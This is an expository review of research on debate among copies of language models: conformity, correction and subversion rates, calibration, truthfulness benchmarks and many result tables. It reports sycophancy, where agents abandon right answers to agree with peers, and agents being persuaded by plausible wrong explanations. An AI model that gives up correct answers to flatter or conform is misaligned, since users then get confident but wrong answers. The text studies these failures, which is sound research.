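Suppose the odds between a right idea and a wrong one start out even. Two peers give the same wrong answer, and each of their texts is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. A third peer gives a derivation that is eight times as likely under the right idea. The odds become 8 to 4 (2 × 2), or 2 to 1 in favour of the right idea, even though most peers are wrong. If the third text were only twice as likely under the right idea, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong idea.

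Yoa and colleagues set out the assumptions behind Hu, Tan and colleagues' proofs. The proofs rely on Estornell and Liu's assumption that texts affect an agent only through the idea it infers from them. They also require at least one opening text that fits the true idea better than it fits any other. Accuracy in the next round is then higher than it would be without such a text. With some further technical conditions, the debate's final answer is also right more often than a vote on the opening answers.

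The first of these results compares a debate that contains a good text with one that doesn't, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises from one round to the next. The second requires a good opening text, which is least likely on hard questions. Neither result contradicts Choi and colleagues' theorem, because the two theories make different assumptions about how much weight a good text carries.

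Yoa and colleagues argue that a system should therefore start a debate only when a good text is likely to make a difference. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gain over a single agent is at least

chance that the agent is uncertain × chance that a peer then has a good text × improvement from reading it

If an agent is uncertain about 30% of questions, a peer has a good text for half of those, and reading it raises the agent's chance of being right by 20 points, then overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. But the proof also assumes that peers without a good text do no harm on average, and in several of the experiments below, peers did considerable harm.

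### The balance of corrections and subversions

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for whether a round of debate raises or lowers accuracy. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

p + (1 − p)a − pb

This is higher than p only if p is below the threshold

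p* = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at an accuracy of 0.60 gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. A group that starts at 0.90 gains 0.03 and loses 0.09, so it falls to 0.84. In both groups an agent is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, but the more accurate group has few wrong answers to correct. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both groups closer to 0.75.

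The martingale is a special case. Copying peers at random leaves average accuracy unchanged, whatever it was at the start. For example, suppose each agent has a 50% chance of copying a randomly chosen peer, and 60% of peers are right. Then a is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, b is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6, the group's current accuracy.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both rates in debates among ten copies of a model. They used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The thresholds in the table are calculated from these rates.

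| Test | Model | Correction rate | Subversion rate | Threshold | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 25.6% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 24.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 19.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 57.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 53.7% |
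| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 46.0% |

On MMLU-Hard, each model's accuracy with a single answer was already within four points of its threshold, so debate could raise the agents' average only a little. On GSM-Hard, Ministral gave up a right answer 70% of the time after reading its peers' answers, and it was less accurate after debate than with a single answer.

The threshold applies to the agents' average accuracy, which can change differently from the accuracy of their vote. The formula also treats a and b as constant, though both probably depend on how many peers are right. The measured rates include changes the agents would have made without peers, so they don't isolate the effect of the peers.

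### Asking again without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran each group in two other ways to separate the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt. In one, the agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the other, they also received peers' texts about unrelated problems. The last three columns of the table give the accuracy of a vote among the ten agents after three rounds.

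| Test | Model | One answer | Revising alone | Unrelated texts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
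| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate scored below revising alone in all six cases and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It was significantly worse than the better of the two controls with Qwen and Ministral, but not with Llama. On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's score compared with a single answer, but revising alone did slightly better, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have been misleading.

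The design may have put debate at a disadvantage. The program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which could have removed the step an agent needed, and it listed the most confident peers first. But when Qwen agents read two or four peers instead of nine, debate still did no better than revising alone. All the results except Qwen's on GSM-Hard come from only 100 questions per test.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of the failure on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of the truth. They report that Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. That figure probably includes many agents that already held the most common answer. Agents with a right answer kept it 87% of the time, so 85.5% of all agents can't have changed their minds. Debate also raised the share of agents that agreed from 81.7% to 90.1%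 while lowering accuracy, which is better evidence of conformity.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. Two models exchanged feedback once, and a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, judged the result. The judge's verdict was more accurate than a debater's self-reflection in 20 of 21 settings. But both debaters' own final answers beat self-reflection in only 9 settings, so much of the advantage may have come from the judge.

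### Peers' answers against peers' reasons

An agent that reads a peer's response sees both an answer and the reasons for it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on just over 1,000 of them. Each agent then answered each of those questions again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its original answer. It reconsidered alone in the first, saw only its peers' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

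| | Opening answers | Alone | Peers' answers | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed their answer | – | 37.0% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy of individual agents | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy of the vote on all 4,900 questions | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Tokens per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

The first two rows cover only questions on which the agents disagreed. On those questions, more than a third of the agents changed their answers without reading anything from a peer. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning made individual agents 3.7 points more accurate but didn't improve the vote, because it turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong. Given the margin of error, the effect on the vote could be about 0.6 points in either direction.

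To isolate conformity, Hao, Wu and colleagues looked at 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of them, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. Of these switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after reading the peers' reasoning. Of those switches, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 abandoned a right one. Switches prompted by the reasoning were therefore no more likely to help than to harm.

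These totals obscure the agents' preference for right answers, because peers can only correct a wrong agent if at least one of them is right. Nearly half of the wrong agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone had no right peer. Hao, Wu and colleagues therefore compared wrong agents that had at least one right peer with agents that were right at the start, after adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's opening answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of these wrong agents switched to the right answer, and 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%.

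Agents were more likely to switch to right answers than to wrong ones, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale. The gap was about nine points when agents saw only their peers' answers and eight when they also saw the full reasoning. Reading the reasoning made agents more willing to switch to both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Perhaps an agent checks a suggested answer against what it already knows, and a peer's explanation adds little to that check.

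An agent's accuracy depends heavily on how many of its peers are right. When Hao, Wu and colleagues chose the four peers' answers themselves, accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One right peer against three wrong ones raised accuracy by only 8.4 points, even though this is where debate could improve most on a vote. The results show that correction and subversion rates are far from constant, so the threshold formula is only a rough guide.

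Bad arguments can also persuade agents. In another test, one peer gave GPT-4o and two other models a wrong answer, presented in one of four ways. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had been prone to switching to a wrong answer, so the rates of switching are higher than in an ordinary debate.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
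| Wrong answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer and a plausible wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages are how often the agent gave the peer's wrong answer. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible explanation. General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so apparently only some models are swayed by text that merely looks like an argument. The explanations were also longer than the other messages, which may account for some of their effect.

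### Changes made before the agent reasons

After reading its peers' responses, an agent usually writes out some reasoning and then gives its new answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning causes the agent to change its answer. They had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, and ran a second version in which the agents revised the same number of times without seeing one another's responses. They then repeated the turns in which an agent had changed its answer, but made it answer right after reading, without writing out its reasoning first.

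With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of changes during debate, compared with 22.3% during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% with Gemma-4-E4B. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer made little difference, but inserting reasoning about another question cut Qwen's gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 points to 4.6.

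In many of these turns, then, the agent's answer was settled before it wrote its explanation, so the explanation isn't a reliable guide to why the answer changed. But a sound argument could also change the agent's answer while it is reading, so an early change isn't necessarily blind conformity.

Batra and colleagues therefore showed Qwen either its peers' answers alone or their reasoning without the line that stated the final answer. They measured how much each version raised the odds of the peer's answer over Qwen's old one. The answers alone multiplied the odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning alone by about 3.7, which is another point against treating the texts as just votes. But the reasoning usually makes the answer obvious even without the last line, so part of its effect may still come from the answer.

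The agents became less independent, whatever changed their minds. On questions where they disagreed at the start, Batra and colleagues found that three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, and as 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group adopted the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The vote after three rounds was about one percentage point more accurate than the opening vote with Qwen and Gemma, and the gain with Llama could have been due to chance.

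### Agreement without a change of position

More recent models seem to hold their positions more firmly, at least on matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The groups included versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. On each turn, Qian prompted the model to seek common ground or to test another model's position, or left the tone open.

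The models reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model judged the replies without seeing these reports, and its judgments mostly matched them. But the debating models' answers to the survey questions stayed the same between the start of a debate and a member's last turn in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

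Although these answers were stable, Qian also found smaller changes in how strongly a model agreed with its own earlier statements. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, though the probability of its chosen option barely changed. Inkling's rating rarely changed. A debate can therefore weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its conclusion, and a count of final answers would not show this.

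The study shows that expressions of agreement and disagreement are a poor guide to whether a member has changed position, and that a designer can produce either by changing the prompt. It does not show that newer models are immune to conformity. Opinion questions have no right answer that a peer could point out, and members who choose the same option at the start have no reason to switch. Each member also faced only one or two others, while an agent in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates faced nine.

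### When agents hold different evidence

In most debates, every agent sees the same question and nothing else. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents can't contain any information about the answer that isn't already in the question. A perfect reasoner would do just as well with the question alone. Real models aren't perfect reasoners, so they may still benefit from reading a calculation they could have done themselves, as agent 1 did in the treasure-chest debate. But the debate is then only another way to use computation, and it should be compared with taking more samples or reasoning for longer.

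Exchanging messages can help when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose that three agents each see the result of a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the results can do no better than guess, but after a single exchange of messages every agent can know all three and work out the answer.

Real models may fail to make that exchange. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, described earlier, the evidence that all the agents shared pointed to a wrong candidate, while the evidence divided among them pointed to the right one. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile. Debate found the right candidate only 18.2% of the time, far less often than a single agent with all the evidence did.

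Debate also did worse than the version with unrelated messages. The unrelated messages seem to have helped by keeping agents from settling on the wrong candidate. They probably didn't help agents find the right one, since that version scored about what guessing would give. In the opening round, 79% of answers named the wrong candidate that the shared evidence favoured. When all four peers named that candidate too, an agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the debate and 63.0% of the time with unrelated messages.

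The comparison is imperfect because the version with unrelated messages used 48% more tokens. The same four candidate names also appeared in every question, so a message about another question could still suggest a name. But the result rules out the simple explanation that debate worked because agents pooled their evidence. Agents seldom mentioned all their evidence, and they rarely reconsidered once they had agreed on a candidate.

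When agents hold different documents, the obvious first step is to put all the evidence into one prompt. If privacy or length makes that impossible, agents should probably report their evidence before they name an answer, so that an early majority doesn't form around the shared facts. A small exploratory test used split Python problems and a way to verify solutions. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than a version with unrelated messages, but the test had only 80 problems, so the lead could have been due to chance.

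### Protecting answers that match the majority

If debate turns too many right answers into wrong ones, one remedy is to make some answers harder to change. Choi and colleagues tried two rules with Qwen2.5-7B. Under the first, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority kept it. Under the second, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the previous round's majority answer and otherwise answered again as usual. The table gives average accuracy over their seven tests when every agent read all the other agents' answers. The scores for ordinary debate differ slightly from those in their main comparison.

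| Method | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| Keep answers that match the majority | 76.3% | 75.2% |
| Copy the majority 30% of the time | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Both rules beat ordinary debate, but neither beat the 76.9% average of the vote on the opening answers. This isn't surprising, since the rules pull the debate back toward that vote. They reduce subversion when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, the first rule stops its members from learning from a minority that has the right answer.

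Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that locked an answer as soon as it was right, which requires an answer key. It raised accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, 12 points above ordinary debate. That gap overstates what a better debate could achieve, because an agent that guesses again in every round will sometimes pick the right option by luck, and the rule will then lock it in. On HH-RLHF, where there are only two replies to choose from, locking raised the score from 50.7% to 59.7%.

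### Hiding who wrote what

Agents may also give a text too much or too little weight because of its author. Batra and colleagues tested this by swapping only the labels, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous answer and the agent's text appeared as the peer's. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would choose its answer by 2.1 with Qwen, 3.0 with Llama and 3.7 with Gemma. Moving a text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

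In another 2025 paper, *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues propose making all the texts anonymous, which would remove this preference. The preference has no good justification in a group of copies, because an agent's own answer is no more likely to be right than a peer's. But it may still help. Du and colleagues' agents were more often right at the end of a debate when the prompt made them stubborn, and agents who can't recognise their own work might give in to a majority sooner. Batra and colleagues measured only how the labels affected agents' preferences, so their results don't show whether anonymous debates are more accurate.

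Anonymity also hides useful information when the agents differ in ability. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the status did, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. A designer who has reliable records of each model's accuracy could therefore remove names and titles but keep the records.

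### Teaching agents when to hold firm

Telling agents to be more independent tends to suppress good changes along with bad ones. Hao, Wu and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which agents would switch to a peer's answer, using only information available before the exchange. They then gave the 20% most likely to switch a prompt that encouraged independence. Among those agents, switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to right by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which is well within the range of chance.

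The same kind of prompt worked when the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that were right, had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, and were at high risk of giving in. In this group, the prompt reduced harmful switches by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. So the prompt can make agents keep their answers, but a real system has no answer key to show which agents should. The statistical model was much better at predicting whether an agent would switch than whether the switch would do harm.

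The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion. If training or prompting halves the correction rate from 0.3 to 0.15 and the subversion rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold stays at 0.75 and the group moves toward it more slowly. The threshold rises only if the subversion rate falls by a larger proportion than the correction rate. Training a model to resist every challenge would therefore be no better than training it to accept every challenge. The training examples would need to include wrong agents facing good arguments as well as right agents facing bad ones, with a reward for ending on the right answer.

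An outside check can change the ratio without training. Suppose a program tests each proposed change and blocks 80% of subversions but only 10% of corrections. The correction rate falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and the subversion rate from 0.1 to 0.02, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.93. The group that started at 0.90 would improve slightly, to 0.91, instead of falling to 0.84.

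## Checking truthfulness and calibration

Most of the tests described so far mark one final answer per question as right or wrong, but a test of a biography has to check each claim separately. Users also need to know which answers to trust, so a debate that makes every answer look equally certain can do harm even if it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### The 2023 biographies

Du and colleagues ran three tests of factual accuracy alongside their reasoning tests. In the largest, the same GPT-3.5 model wrote short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists as bullet points. Another used 100 MMLU questions, and the third required the agents to name a legal chess move. The table gives scores in percent, with standard errors.

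| Method | Biographies | MMLU | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 29.3 ± 2.6 |
| One agent with self-reflection | 68.3 ± 2.9 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 38.8 ± 2.9 |
| Debate | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 71.1 ± 4.6 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

On biographies, debate beat a single agent by 7.8 points, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent. It beat self-reflection by 5.5 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Like the reasoning results, these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but how Du and colleagues graded the biographies still matters because later tests have a similar problem.

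Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each person from Wikipedia. They then asked ChatGPT whether the generated biography was consistent with each fact, one at a time, and it replied "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They ignored the uncertain cases, so the score appears to be the share of "yes" among the remaining replies.

Suppose the list has ten facts, and a biography agrees with four, contradicts two and doesn't mention the other four. It scores 4/6, or 67%. Adding three invented prizes wouldn't change the score, because ChatGPT only checked facts on the list, a gap Du and colleagues acknowledge. Omissions don't lower the score either. If the agents delete the two wrong claims, the biography scores 100%, although it covers only four of the ten facts. Debate could therefore have raised the score by correcting errors or just by leaving out doubtful details.

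Du and colleagues didn't run a vote on any of the three factual tests because they considered the responses hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to count. Without a vote, the tests don't separate the effect of reading other agents' texts from the effect of having several attempts.

### Biographies with a stronger baseline

Ferreira and colleagues returned to this task in 2026, with 23 open models and 40 computer scientists. They split each generated biography into single claims instead of starting from a list of facts. Three language models that took no part in the debates compared each claim with a reference article and marked it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Claim precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and contradicted claims.

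| Method | Claim precision |
|---|---|
| One agent | 54.6% |
| Debate among three | 55.6% |
| Debate among three with varied personas | 51.8% |
| Nine independent biographies, pooled | 64.6% |

Debate scored one point higher than a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the pooled biographies were significantly better than a single agent's. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents write more precise biographies independently than after reading each other's.

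The comparison with nine independent biographies doesn't quite isolate the effect of reading. The judges scored those biographies as a pool but scored each debater's last biography separately, and Ferreira and colleagues link the large margin to how the pooling worked. The debaters' last biographies might have gained from pooling too. The comparison with one agent is more informative about the effect of reading because neither side was pooled, and the difference there was close to zero.

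Claim precision also has a version of the 2023 problem. It catches invented claims that the reference article contradicts, but if the article doesn't mention an invented prize, for example, the judges mark the claim as unverifiable and it isn't counted in the score. The results also depended on the choice of judge. The loss with personas was significant only according to the judge from Google's Gemma family, and Ferreira and colleagues had no human ratings of the claims to settle such disagreements.

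### Which false details disagreement can remove

Du and colleagues found that copies of a model often gave different dates and institutions for the same person when the model was unsure. After reading each other's biographies, the copies tended to drop those details or settle on one version. This can make a text more truthful because details invented independently rarely match.

Suppose three agents each make up a prize, choosing from 20 equally plausible ones. The chance that at least one of the other two picks the same prize as the first is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. A rule that keeps only details found in two or more biographies would therefore delete about nine in ten invented prizes. It would also delete some true details. If each agent mentions a certain true fact half the time, an agent that mentions it will be the only one to do so 25% of the time.

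Agents in a debate don't apply a fixed rule like this. One agent may copy a claim that another invented, and the claim then looks better supported because it appears in two biographies. This copying can't happen when the agents write independently and a program compares their texts.

Disagreement can't remove an error that all the agents share. If the models learned from many sources that Einstein failed mathematics at school, each may repeat the story, and none will challenge it. Copies of a model can also share a wrong preference that no source explains. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing how strongly a model's samples agree on wrong answers with the agreement found in two simulations. In the first, wrong votes are spread evenly across all the wrong options. In the second, they follow the model's preferences on each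 question, as estimated from other samples. If the real agreement is higher than in the first simulation but similar to that in the second, the model's preferences explain the excess.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how errors affect debate when one agent has them and when all agents share them. Three agents using the model GLM-4.7-Flash debated questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Before some debates, one or all of the agents received a false claim. In others, they received a relevant passage that was true. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies on the same 114 questions.

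| What the agents received | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| A false fact, one agent | 82 |
| A false fact, all three agents | 63 |
| A true passage, one agent | 96 |
| A true passage, all three agents | 100 |

A false fact given to all three agents did about twice as much harm as one given to a single agent, so the two agents that hadn't seen it provided some protection. But that protection was far from complete, because the group still answered 18 fewer questions correctly when one agent was misinformed. True passages didn't help. The agents already did well without them, and facts may matter less on moral questions than on a test of knowledge, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

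### Questions based on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because they believe a myth. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes each question as having a correct answer and several plausible false ones. TruthfulQA is a hard test for any method that relies on disagreement, because a model that has learned a myth may repeat it in most of its runs.

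Hu, Tan and colleagues compared debate with voting on TruthfulQA, using seven agents, up to ten rounds and no retrieval of documents.

| Model | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.4% | 40.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.8% | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 55.1% | 57.1% | 57.4% |

Debate beat voting with three models and lost with one, and their average scores are almost equal. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so no single difference between debate and voting is convincing. The paper calls these margins standard errors, but for voting and debate they match 95% margins on TruthfulQA's full set of 817 questions. Debate could also use up to ten times as many responses as the vote. A larger vote might have done better, although extra votes don't help on questions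 where a myth is the model's most common answer.

The results give little reason to expect debate to correct common misconceptions, but they don't rule it out, because a debate may correct some myths and spread others. Reporting the corrections and the new errors separately would show whether this happens. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its questions.

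### Debates with access to documents

Agents that can look things up may correct an error they all share, because a document can contain something none of them knew. Debate with retrieval is therefore a different method from the ones tested above, and a good result for it is only weak evidence that debate works without documents.

In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two agents debate whether a claim is true, each with its own way of finding documents. In every round, each agent writes a search query, reads the results and writes a response. From the second round on, it also reads the other agent's previous response, so it can search for evidence on the points in dispute. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a judge reads the whole debate and decides. The judge also receives scores for how relevant each agent's responses were and how well those responses matched its documents.

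*MAD-Fact* (2025) uses debate to check long texts that another model has written. It compares three rules for retrieval: agents may choose when to search, agents must search and base their arguments on what they find, or the system adjusts how much they search during the debate. Checking a text is easier to score than writing one, because each claim gets a verdict that the tester can compare with a label.

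As with other tools, a fair test lets a single agent and a vote run the same searches, because otherwise the documents alone could explain any gain. The results with GLM-4.7-Flash suggest that the quality of the documents matters too, since one agent with a false fact hurt the results far more than true passages helped.

### Why agreement means less after a debate

Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents, and a small example shows how much weaker it can be.

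Take five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on two-way questions. As calculated earlier, a majority of them is right 68% of the time, but the split of the vote tells a user more than that:

| Opening vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 9% | 88% |
| 4–1 | 34% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 58% | 60% |

If the agents then debate and all adopt the majority's answer, the group is still right 68% of the time, but every debate ends with a 5–0 vote. A user who treats that vote as five independent answers that agree will expect the group to be right 88% of the time. The final vote also no longer shows which questions began 5–0 and which began 3–2, so the user can't tell which answers need checking.

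Real debates don't always follow the majority, and a good argument can give agents a sound reason to agree. But the tester can only know how much to trust their agreement by measuring how often unanimous groups are right after a debate.

### Counting unanimous errors

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this measurement in the MMLU-Pro experiment described earlier, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions.

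| | Five independent answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and wrong | 2.4% (6 questions) | 16.4% (41 questions) |
| Expected calibration error | 7.9 points | 27.1 points |

The confidence in a debate's answer was the share of the five agents that gave it in the last round, so an answer given by four agents had 80% confidence. The agents didn't state this figure themselves.

With this definition, unanimous errors account for much of the debate's calibration error. Unanimous answers have a confidence of 100%, so if they form their own group, the gap between that group's confidence and accuracy is its share of wrong answers. After weighting by size, the group's contribution to the calibration error is the percentage of all questions on which the agents were unanimous and wrong. That is 16.4 of the debate's 27.1 points, compared with 2.4 of the 7.9 points for independent answers.

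A difference of 35 questions out of 250 is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only one small model on one test. A stronger model would leave fewer errors, and a group of different models might agree less readily. The result also depends on using vote shares as confidence, so a system that never shows users the final vote wouldn't mislead them in this way.

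Tests by Hu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the pattern isn't limited to Llama. On JudgeBench, where agents choose the better of two responses, the agents often disagreed in their opening answers. By the second round, the seven agents in most groups were either all right or all wrong, and this happened with all four models. The best model was right only 68% of the time after debate, so many groups must have agreed on a wrong answer.

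### Confidence that agents state themselves

A system could ask the agents how sure they are instead of counting votes. Du and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that copies of a model claimed high confidence even when they gave different answers to the same question. The team also found that after agreeing on a wrong answer, agents confidently confirmed that it was correct.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates among ten copies of a model and found that the copies were overconfident in every setting they tested. On GSM-Hard, copies of Ministral-3-8B stated an average confidence of 98.1% after debate but were right 14.4% of the time.

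Debate narrowed the gap between agents' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, which makes high average confidence harder to correct. When Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers alone, its confidence on MMLU-Hard was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After debate, the gap was only 1.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Hard, the gap was 9.3 points after revising alone and 7.4 after debate.

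These figures also limit what confidence-weighted voting can do. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral groups, all ten agents stated exactly the same confidence, so weighting their votes by confidence gives the same answer as a plain vote.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested a different task, in which agents judged whether a source text supports a claim. Their confidence separated right from wrong judgements slightly better in the second round than in the first. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.535 to 0.606. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no help.

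Even after that rise, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Judgements stated with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those stated with 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time. An agent's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, so the agents mostly kept the confidence they started with. Its correlation with whether the agent was right was only 0.10. The small gain could also have come from making a second attempt.

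Stronger models don't automatically solve this. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate MMLU questions, and used a judge's score to decide when to stop. The stopping rule has to distinguish between two kinds of outcome, but their average scores, taken from only 40 questions, were 0.95 and 0.93. The scores were therefore almost useless for deciding when to stop, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit. The paper suggests that a judge might do better if it read the whole debate instead of just the final positions.

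### A case where debate improved calibration

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better calibration after debate, but for human judges rather than the models. The judges rated their confidence in a claim, either read a debate between AI systems or talked to a single AI adviser, and then rated their confidence again.

The paper measures the result with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Always giving 50% confidence results in a score of 0.25.

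| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Both groups started with worse Brier scores than someone would get by always saying 50%. Those who read a debate ended up slightly better than that baseline, while those with one adviser ended up much worse and were very overconfident. The Brier score also improves when people get more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, but the paper's plots of confidence against accuracy show the same pattern.

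The difference from peer debate may have arisen because the judges kept seeing both sides. In a judged debate, the opponent has to keep arguing even when one answer looks stronger. In a peer debate, the agents usually come to agree, and each then reads several texts supporting its own answer. The human result therefore doesn't imply that peer debate would improve the agents' own calibration.

### Correcting confidence afterwards

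A program can use questions with known answers to convert raw confidence into better estimates. If answers with 100% agreement are right 70% of the time on those questions, it can report 70% for such answers. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) tested several such methods on groups of agents that communicate. The ECE was 18.0 points when confidence was the share of agents that chose the winning answer, and the best conversion reduced it to 7.0.

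Such a conversion can't recover information that the vote has lost. If a debate that began 3–2 and one that began 5–0 both end 5–0, any rule based only on the final vote must give them the same confidence. Platt scaling, one of the methods, fits a smooth curve from raw confidence to probability. The curve doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stayed at 0.728.

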